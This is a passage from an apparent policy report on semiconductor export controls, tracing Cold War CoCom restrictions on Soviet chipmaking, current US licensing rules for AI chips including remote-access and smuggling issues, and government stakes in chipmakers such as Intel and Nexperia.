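Pentagon officials attacked the panel's work. Stephen Bryen, who ran the department's export control office, said that its recommendations "would unwind what is a very effective program", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987). The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a 1985 Pentagon estimate that lost technology cost Western defence budgets between $20 billion and $50 billion a year. That estimate covers leaks that happened despite the controls. A comparison with Finan's costs would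 require an estimate of the leaks the controls prevented.

The National Academies' panel report *Balancing the National Interest* called export controls appropriate when allies apply them together, and judged that American efforts to strengthen them since the late 1970s had been necessary. It mainly criticized rules that the United States imposed alone.

### Closed conferences and withdrawn papers

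Officials also tried to stop Soviet scientists learning about chips from American researchers. An early case involved magnetic bubble memory, which stored data as tiny magnetised spots in a thin film. It suited missiles and aircraft because it had no moving parts and kept its contents when the power went off. In February 1980 the American Vacuum Society was about to hold a small meeting on it in Santa Barbara, California. The Commerce Department warned the organisers that letting Soviet-bloc scientists listen could amount to exporting technical data without a licence. The society withdrew those scientists' invitations and had other foreign participants promise not to pass on what they heard to communist countries.

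Soviet weapons designers wanted bubble memory. The Pentagon's white paper lists it among Soviet acquisitions, for use in tactical missiles, so they got at least part of the technology before late 1985 despite the controls. Commercially, bubble memory soon lost out to ordinary memory chips and hard disks.

The Pentagon's Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme, which began in 1980 to develop faster and denser chips for weapons, caused a longer argument. Some of the work took place at universities. Defense officials held that export rules covered details of chip design and manufacture even when the work was unclassified, and they wanted universities to limit foreign researchers' access to such work. In February 1981 the presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California protested to three cabinet secretaries. Foreign students made up a large part of American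 engineering departments, so a professor could hardly teach chip design while withholding it from them.

Shortly before an August 1982 optics conference in San Diego, the Pentagon went further and objected that authors with Defense Department funding had not cleared their papers for release. They withdrew more than a hundred papers. As with cryptography grants, the government had the most control over people whose work it paid for. These disputes led to a National Academies study, the Corson report, and then to a 1985 presidential directive, both covered in a later section.

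According to the white paper, Soviet planners named at least 35 conferences worldwide as possible sources of data in the late 1970s, and judged some of the data they collected there to be among the most useful for their military projects. But they estimated that material from a group of the most valuable conferences saved about 100 man-years of work, while documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar probably saved over a thousand. Soviet academic and scientific bodies, which collected openly at universities and conferences, supplied only about 5% of the most significant acquisitions, while intelligence services were involved in about 90%. Most of what Soviet planners wanted from universities was applied engineering. So a rule that shut foreigners out of basic research would have interfered with a great deal of American science and stopped little of what the Soviets were acquiring.

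### Western controls or Soviet industry?

The controls obstructed Soviet buyers. In the early 1980s, Soviet industries filed more than 3,500 requests a year for specific Western items, and collectors met about a third of them. The Pentagon's analysts took the unmet requests as a sign that export controls and counterintelligence were having some effect. Smuggled machines also arrived without the maker's engineers, spare parts or training, and a chip factory is hard to run without these. If the lag halved while thousands of Western machines were getting in, a complete supply would probably have reduced it further.

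The Soviet Union did not become a leader in chips even with a plant full of Western equipment. The white paper blamed weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation from the West. Copying added to the problem, because designers who copied Intel's chips could start only after Intel had finished. Each ministry still had reason to copy, since it could save money that way and had no competitors to lose business to if it was late.

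American chipmakers learned to make chips cheaply by selling huge numbers of them to civilians. Miller (2022) recounts in *Rewire* that integrated circuits that cost $50 in 1962 cost about a dollar a decade later. Soviet factories made chips mainly for the military and had no comparable consumer market. Miller also finds that countries that built successful chip industries, such as Taiwan and South Korea, pushed their firms to sell abroad, while industrial policy aimed at the home market nearly always failed.

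Taiwan is an awkward comparison, however, because it could buy American machines, recruit engineers from Texas Instruments and sell to American customers, all of which CoCom denied to the Soviet Union. CoCom therefore caused some of the isolation that the white paper attributed to Soviet failings, though Soviet leaders would have restricted foreign contacts in any case. Russia's failure to build a leading chip industry after CoCom ended is weak evidence that the deeper causes were domestic, because the Russian economy was collapsing at the time and some export controls remained.

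Any exact figure for how much the controls delayed Soviet chipmaking would be overconfident, and nobody in the 1980s had a sound way to calculate one either. The Soviet Union would probably have lagged several years behind the West even under free trade. The controls probably added a few more years, mainly by making production and test equipment scarce, but they did little to stop the copying of individual chips. The restrictions on conferences and papers probably added almost nothing to the delay.

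### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Its members kept their existing lists until the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Wassenaar has more than 40 members, including Russia but not China. They still agree unanimously on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but each government decides its own licences, and none can veto another's sale as CoCom members could. Members report some sales and refusals to one another. The Heritage Foundation's *Export Controls and National Security* dismisses the arrangement as a "registry of exports". That criticism is reasonable about the loss of the veto, but it understates the importance of the lists, which many countries use as the basis for their export laws.

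The United States kept trying to hold Russia and China at least two generations behind in chipmaking. Miller notes that this was easy until recently because China's industry was backward. Wassenaar was little use when the United States wanted stricter rules, because any member, including Russia, can block an addition to the lists. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, judge the existing multilateral system too slow and inflexible for the controls imposed on China. The United States introduced those controls alone in October 2022 and then had to negotiate separately with the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking machines.

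## How does export licensing control AI chips today, and does it work?

The controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 work through a list that BIS maintains. Category 3A090 covers AI chips, and 4A090 covers the computers and circuit boards that contain them. The licensing requirement also extends to related ".z" entries (Holland & Knight, 2026). These cover products, such as servers with strong encryption, that are listed for another reason but contain a controlled chip.

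BIS has said it aims to limit China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. It has rewritten the rules many times since 2022, and the latest version took effect on 19 November 2026.

### Which chips need a licence

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. That is more than three times the 4,800 at which a chip falls into 3A090.a, the stricter part of the category.

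A limit on TPP alone would be easy to evade. Nvidia could split the H100 design into four smaller chips with a TPP of about 3,950 each, and a customer could buy four. BIS therefore also measures performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor die in square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4, and each quarter-sized chip would have the same density. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls into 3A090.a if its density is 5.92 or more.

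A second group, 3A090.b, covers weaker chips. A chip falls in this group if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density is between 1.6 and 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is between 3.2 and 5.92. The figures below come from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 and H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
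| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Below both groups |

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, and its total processing performance (TPP) is 32 points under the export limit. But TPP doesn't measure memory speed. A chip that answers chatbot requests spends much of its time fetching data from memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. The H20 was therefore good for running large models, even though its limited processing power made it poor for training them.

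### American rules for chips made in Taiwan

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips mostly in Taiwan, so many of them never enter the United States. The *foreign direct product rule* brings them under US licensing anyway. It covers a foreign-made chip if the maker used listed American software or technology, or if essential equipment in the factory was made using such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American tools, so the rule covers almost all advanced AI chips.

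BIS applies the same reasoning to Chinese chips. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend processors "risks violating" US rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

A chip export can require a licence because of the destination or the customer. The customer test covers companies headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", and companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Country Group D:5 is the US list of more than 20 countries under arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Chips for a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore need a licence even if they will stay there. This requirement dates from November 2023, and exporters had begun to doubt whether it was still in force after later changes. BIS confirmed in June 2026 that it was (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced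 Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

The review policy determines how hard a licence is to get. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant has an unusually good case. Under case-by-case review, it starts with no preference, and under a presumption of approval, it favours the applicant.

### From a near-ban to licensed sales

The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had the computing power of the A100 and H100 but slower connections. Chinese companies bought them legally for about a year, and DeepSeek trained on H800s.

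BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by replacing the connection speed test with one based on performance density. It also widened the licence requirement to 43 countries because China was obtaining chips through intermediaries elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and extended its foreign direct product rules to more chipmaking equipment.

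In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the most ambitious version of these controls, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country and put a new control on the trained parameters of some AI models. Eighteen allies could receive chips largely freely, while licence applications for embargoed countries were likely to be refused. Every other country had a quota of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A country could double its quota by giving the US government certain assurances. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce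 the rule.

Policy on sales to China then changed several times. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, although the chip was below the published thresholds, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August it did so in return for a share of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

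In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS now reviews license applications for exports to China and Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.

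The Federal Register lists the export conditions. The exporter must certify that American buyers lose no supply, and it may send China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely, and every shipment must pass checks in the United States before export.

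Nvidia can apply to send China up to half as many H200s as American customers buy, which is a generous limit. If American customers bought 500,000, Nvidia could apply to send China 250,000, with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 4 billion. That is five times the basic quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given a friendly country such as India or Poland. BIS can still refuse any application, and Beijing can block the chips. In January 2026, Chinese customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter.

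### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

While direct sales to China were restricted, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies, a practice that appeared to be legal. Some of the chips probably went on to China, but there was little reason to risk smuggling them if a customer could use the same chips over a network.

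BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is mainly an attempt to stop this. (Its text refers to "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence because an executive order changed the official term.) An exporter now needs a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the centre will give companies headquartered in embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips involved, so the threshold is about 760 H100s:

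*12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758*

With Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, it is only about 330 chips.

An operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings, because the rule includes chips in "linked data centres", which share work and resources as one system. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter also needs a licence if it has reason to know that, for example, a Malaysian company is renting the chips to train a model for a Chinese one. Foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts are normally exempt from US export rules, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this exemption does not apply here.

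If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it had no part in importing them. Suppliers must warn recipients about this, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not said what it will consider, or what happens to a centre that applies in time but gets no answer. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

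Exporters must also collect evidence of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. Lawyers disagree about what happens if the centre will not provide it. Holland & Knight reads the rule to mean that the exporter is then presumed to know of a prohibited use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) treats the refusal as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Either way, a cautious supplier will probably not sell to a centre that keeps its customer list private.

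DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model took about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. At that rate, a Chinese developer with 758 H100s could complete the run in about five months. So the threshold is low for a cloud business but not trivial for an AI developer. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the TPP of 758 H100s.

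A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. That would be awkward for a single training run, since the chips must exchange data constantly, but it would work well for answering users' requests.

### New destinations and duties on chipmakers

The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS thinks diversion is unusually likely there. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. These five countries bring the total under destination controls to about 45. Most shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, but there is a presumption of approval. BIS can add countries, and it threatens penalties such as import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion.

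The duties on chipmakers respond to an earlier failure. Huawei cannot legally order AI chips from TSMC, but a Chinese design firm, Sophgo, placed orders for dies that ended up in Huawei's processors. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, citing government sources, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Huawei's 910C processor uses two dies, so this was enough for up to a million processors.

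Since January 2025, US rules have presumed that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips unless an approved or authorized company vouches that they are not (Arnold & Porter, *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies*, 2025). The new rule gives factories and packaging firms fewer ways to rebut this presumption when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent, is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. The factory now needs a licence to send a 3A090.a chip anywhere if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. Designers based in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those that BIS has not already approved.

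### May BIS regulate remote access?

BIS used to say that it could not regulate the renting of computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier advice that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it this power. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when the November rule appeared. It is hard to see why BIS needed the bill if it already had the power.

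BIS has a reasonable legal basis for controlling new shipments. It has always licensed the chips, and export law lets it refuse a licence because of how a buyer will use them. Its authority over chips already exported is harder to justify. BIS relies on the regulations' definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use. On that reading, a Malaysian operator who takes on a large Chinese customer counts as having transferred chips that never left the rack. The legal basis for the 90-day deadline is weaker still. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition the required licence would lift.

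Since 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says that this requirement always covered chips in third countries if a Chinese company bought them, directly or indirectly, or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It tells companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. But in May 2025 BIS described training AI models for Chinese companies in foreign data centres as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence work. Such a narrow warning suggests that BIS did not then think most of this business was already illegal. A court might well refuse to punish companies for relying on that guidance.

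A court may not rule on any of this for a long time, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual grounds for challenging a regulation. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the exemption also allowed BIS to issue the rule without consulting the public first. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. A data centre that defied the rule and won its case could still have trouble buying Nvidia's next chips, because BIS licenses those too.

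The US government was divided as well. BIS must now enforce the rule, but its announcement described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign of disagreement between departments.

### Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese licences

The United States depends on other governments most for controlling exports of chipmaking machines. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for the best of the previous type, deep-ultraviolet machines, and a year later it added two older models. Japan has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Taiwan put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its own control list in June 2025, so Taiwanese firms need a permit to supply them.

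Chinese factories bought many chipmaking machines before and between these rules, and more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 went to China. The factories can make finer patterns with the older machines by exposing the same layer of a chip several times. SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips this way, though it takes longer and wastes more silicon. The machines need spare parts and maintenance from their makers, so the allies still have influence over fabs that China has already equipped. CoCom's members had no such influence over Soviet fabs that ran on smuggled machines.

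### Smuggling and the means to catch it

Nobody knows how many AI chips reach China illegally. In a 2025 CNAS report, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on court records, press reports and sellers' claims. If the median is right and all the chips were H100s, their combined total processing performance (TPP) was about 2.2 billion, equal to that of more than 900,000 H20s.

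Prosecutors have caught a small part of this smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,000 chips at about $31,000 each. In March 2026 it charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors alleged that the Southeast Asian company had bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. They also said the group set up dummy servers to fool inspectors.

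The investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, shows how slowly such cases can move. The company had no revenue in 2023 and over $294 million in 2024, and it has faced unproven claims that it sent Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of this, and it has since hired a law firm to count its chips, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*. US Commerce Department investigators began looking at the company in 2024, but Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which relies mainly on press reports, found no public charges as of 1 December 2026.

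Chip smuggling is hard to detect because an inspector has to visit a data centre to check that its chips are there. CNAS reported in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to check their location.

One way to check where a chip is located is to time a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip answers using a secret key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal had to go there and back. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip in Beijing cannot appear to be in Singapore unless the smuggler has extracted its key.

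Nvidia opposed compulsory location checks but said in December 2025 that it had built location software for customers who wanted it. Because the software is optional, smugglers presumably won't turn it on. Location checks also cannot detect remote use, because a rented chip stays where it is supposed to be. The Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act will each lapse if not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

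### How much computing power does China get?

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but independent estimates were close to his. Huawei's 910C has a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 12,500, so 200,000 of them would have a combined TPP similar to the estimates for smuggled chips and legal H20s.

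| Source | Chips | Combined TPP (billion) |
|---|---|---|
| H20s sold legally, 2024 | About 1 million (analysts' estimate) | 2.4 |
| Smuggled chips, 2024 | 140,000 (CNAS median, as H100s) | 2.2 |
| Huawei's output, 2025 | At most 200,000 (BIS testimony) | 2.5 |

Each of these equals 140,000 to 160,000 H100s, or about 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimated at over 15 million H100-equivalents. The table leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, older stock and everything that Chinese companies rent abroad. Still, it suggests that smuggling added as much to China's supply as domestic production did in those years, so stricter enforcement could have reduced that supply considerably.

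Huawei's output is growing. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official who favours the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total computing power would fall relative to Nvidia's, from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster. High-bandwidth memory may limit Huawei even more than fabrication, because the company had relied on a stockpile of foreign memory from before the December 2024 rule.

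Chinese companies have described the shortage themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek said that the model's world knowledge was narrower than that of leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. He gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years.

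Tencent has been less consistent. It told investors in August 2025 that it had enough chips to train its models, but in November it said that limited chip supply had reduced its spending. Companies may exaggerate a shortage to win looser controls, or play it down to reassure shareholders. DeepSeek's admission is more convincing because the company was explaining a weakness in its own product.

### Do the controls work?

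Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called the chip controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% and given the rest to Chinese rivals. Huawei can then spend the money it earns on better chips, and programmers learn to use its software instead of Nvidia's. If Chinese chips later become good enough to export, other countries may adopt them too, and the United States will have lost sales and influence.

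Huang had a large financial interest in this argument, but it still deserves an answer. The usual reply is that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and set up a national fund for it in 2014. Huawei mainly lacks chipmaking machines and memory, not customers. Nvidia also lost little revenue while chips were scarce, because American buyers would take whatever China could not. This reply would be weaker if supply caught up with demand, and it barely addresses software habits, which are hard to reverse. But Beijing told companies to avoid the H20 even when Washington allowed its sale, so looser controls might not have kept China dependent on Nvidia for long.

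Critics can also argue that the controls have disrupted a major industry for only a short lead in AI models. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap is small partly because of more efficient training and partly because developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which takes relatively few chips.

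Supporters reply that the lag would be smaller, or might have disappeared, if Chinese companies could buy any chip they wanted. They add that a country needs computing power to use AI as well as to train it. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies on research, cyber defence or weapons design. This seems to be the strongest argument for the controls, because China can get a method from a published paper or a copied model but would still need the chips to run it on a large scale.

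Whether the United States should let Chinese companies rent chips abroad is harder to decide. The United States can still exert pressure over a chip in Malaysia, and BIS could cut off the customer in a crisis. Renting also gives Chinese companies less reason to buy from Huawei. But a developer can download a finished model in hours and keep it after losing access to the chips, so the case for restricting rentals is stronger for training than for everyday use. The November threshold doesn't make that distinction, since it is based on computing power and exempts only recommendation systems.

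The controls on machines and memory have probably done more than those on finished chips, much as controls on scarce production equipment mattered most under CoCom. A smuggler can hide a server in a container, but an extreme-ultraviolet machine fills several cargo planes and only ASML's engineers can install it. Controls on finished chips have probably raised China's costs and reduced its supply, but nobody can measure well by how much, because Washington changed them so often. In 2026 a Chinese company could apply to buy 10,000 H200 chips, while a Malaysian data centre needed a licence to rent 800 of them to that company.

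## How much of the chip supply do governments own or command, and could they take it all?

No government owns AI chips on a scale close to that on which the United States owned fissionable material after 1946. Export licences restrict where AI chips may go but leave them in private hands. Some governments own shares in chipmakers. Since 2025, the United States has taken a share of the revenue from chip sales to China, and the Netherlands has briefly held power over a chip company's decisions.

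### The US stake in Intel

In August 2025 Intel announced that the US government would buy 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, or 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. The government had already promised Intel this money. Of the total, $5.7 billion was unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion was for a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon.

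The published terms give the government little say over Intel. It has no board seat and no right to inside information, and it must vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a five-year option to buy another 5% of the shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its contract manufacturing business falls below 51%. The option makes it more expensive for Intel to sell its factories, and it is the closest the terms come to letting the government direct the company.

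The way the government got the stake suggests it has more influence than the contract gives it. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) relays WIRED's account of documents from a shareholder lawsuit. According to Intel's notes, a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse, but said he could not predict the consequences. The board's minutes record that the proposed terms were not attractive, and the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The court scheduled a hearing for 10 December 2026.

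A year after the deal, Intel raised $20 billion by selling new shares. According to a Semafor report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *US Government Reportedly Won't Participate In INTC's First Stock Sale Since 1971*, Intel's chief executive contacted the Commerce Secretary beforehand, and the Secretary approved the plan. The terms Intel published include no government right to veto share sales. The government bought none of the new shares, so its percentage stake fell. The 210.5 million new shares alone would reduce a 9.9% stake to about 9.4%.

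The Straits Times' *US government stake in Intel has jumped 300% to US$36 billion* put the stake's paper value at four times the purchase price in April 2026, and a later report put it at $42 billion. About a third of the shares are still in escrow until Intel makes progress on the Pentagon programme. Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*, citing research by Fortune, reports that at least four agencies hold shares in American companies and that nobody keeps a combined list. Of these agencies, only the Development Finance Corporation has clear legal authority to own shares, but the Commerce Department holds the Intel stake.

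### A share of chip sales to China

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling two weaker AI chips, the H20 and the MI308, to China. In return they would get export licences. Lawyers doubted that this was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and export law forbids charging a fee for a licence application.

For the stronger H200, the government used a tariff instead. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* explains that the chips come from Taiwan and had to pass through the United States for testing, so the government charged 25% when they arrived. This is formally a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows, although the chips were bound for China.

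The tariff probably raised little. In July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). For the quarter ending on 25 October, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed H200-generation chips to Chinese customers. If customs had valued all of these chips at their sale price, the government would have collected $600 million. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips but gave no reason.

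Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales.

A revenue share gives the government money but no control over the chips after they are sold. It can also weaken licensing, because refusing a sale on security grounds now costs the Treasury a quarter of the price.

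### State shareholders in Asia

Taiwan's government supplied nearly half of TSMC's capital when the company was founded in 1987. The government's National Development Fund now owns about 6.4% of TSMC and has one seat on the board. Foreign investors hold most of the shares, so the fund can't outvote them. The government has more power through the law, because TSMC needs its approval for large investments abroad. Taiwan can use that requirement to keep TSMC's newest processes at home for longer.

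Japan has put public money into both a chipmaker and a materials supplier. The government has invested 100 billion yen in Rapidus, a new company that plans to make two-nanometre chips, and holds a "golden share" that lets it veto certain major decisions. In 2024 a state-backed fund bought all of JSR for about 900 billion yen. JSR is a leading maker of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that factories need to print circuits. The purchase gave the state full ownership of an important supplier, though other Japanese companies also make photoresists.

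China's main chip fund, the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, has raised about 690 billion yuan (roughly $100 billion) in three rounds since 2014, mostly from the finance ministry, state banks and other public bodies. It has bought shares in SMIC and in makers of memory and chipmaking equipment, so it can decide which gaps in the supply chain to fund first. The results have been uneven, and in 2022 investigators detained several people who had run the fund or managed its money. Huawei, the country's main designer of AI chips, says its employees own it, but officials can direct private companies without owning them, as they did when they discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20.

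### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

The dispute over Nexperia is the best recent evidence of what can happen when a government takes control of a chip company with factories in a rival country. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and household electronics, not AI chips.

The United States put Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the chipmaker Nexperia, on a trade blacklist in December 2024 and warned the Dutch government of more trouble if Nexperia kept its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that on 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, took final authority over Nexperia's decisions. He used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before, which let him block or reverse decisions while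 Wingtech still owned the shares. Separately, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang over alleged mismanagement and gave a Dutch lawyer control of Wingtech's shares.

China responded by blocking exports of the chips, which Nexperia packages in Dongguan. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda had to stop making some cars and other carmakers searched for alternatives. China lifted the ban after Presidents Trump and Xi met in late October, and in November the Dutch minister suspended his order.

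Wingtech did not get Nexperia back, because the court's measures stayed in force. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management. In November it ordered Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese unit not to interfere with the business, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the order has no effect in China, where the Dongguan factory is. Penalties could total up to 300 million euros, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper.

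Nexperia has in effect split in two. The Dutch side has sued for $2 billion, claiming that the Chinese side built its own supply chain and now competes with it. A court in Dongguan has forbidden Nexperia executives and companies to sell shares, assets or patents. The court-appointed Dutch managers have proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese operations while outside investors take a majority of the rest, according to a Wingtech filing reported in ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the managers deny planning to divide the company but will look for investors. The Dutch state held a veto for seven weeks, but it could not control the factory in China during that time.

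The table shows what each arrangement formally gives the state.

| Arrangement | Money | Veto | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stake in Intel | Any rise in the share price | None in the published terms | A penalty for giving up the factories |
| US tariff on chips bound for China | 25% of import value, while sales lasted | None | None |
| Taiwan's stake in TSMC | Dividends | None through the shares | One board seat |
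| Japan's stake in Rapidus | Any future profits | Golden share | Influence as a main funder |
| China's chip fund | Investment returns | Varies with the stake | Choice of what to finance |
| Dutch order at Nexperia | None | Yes, September to November 2025 | Limited |

### Orders that go first

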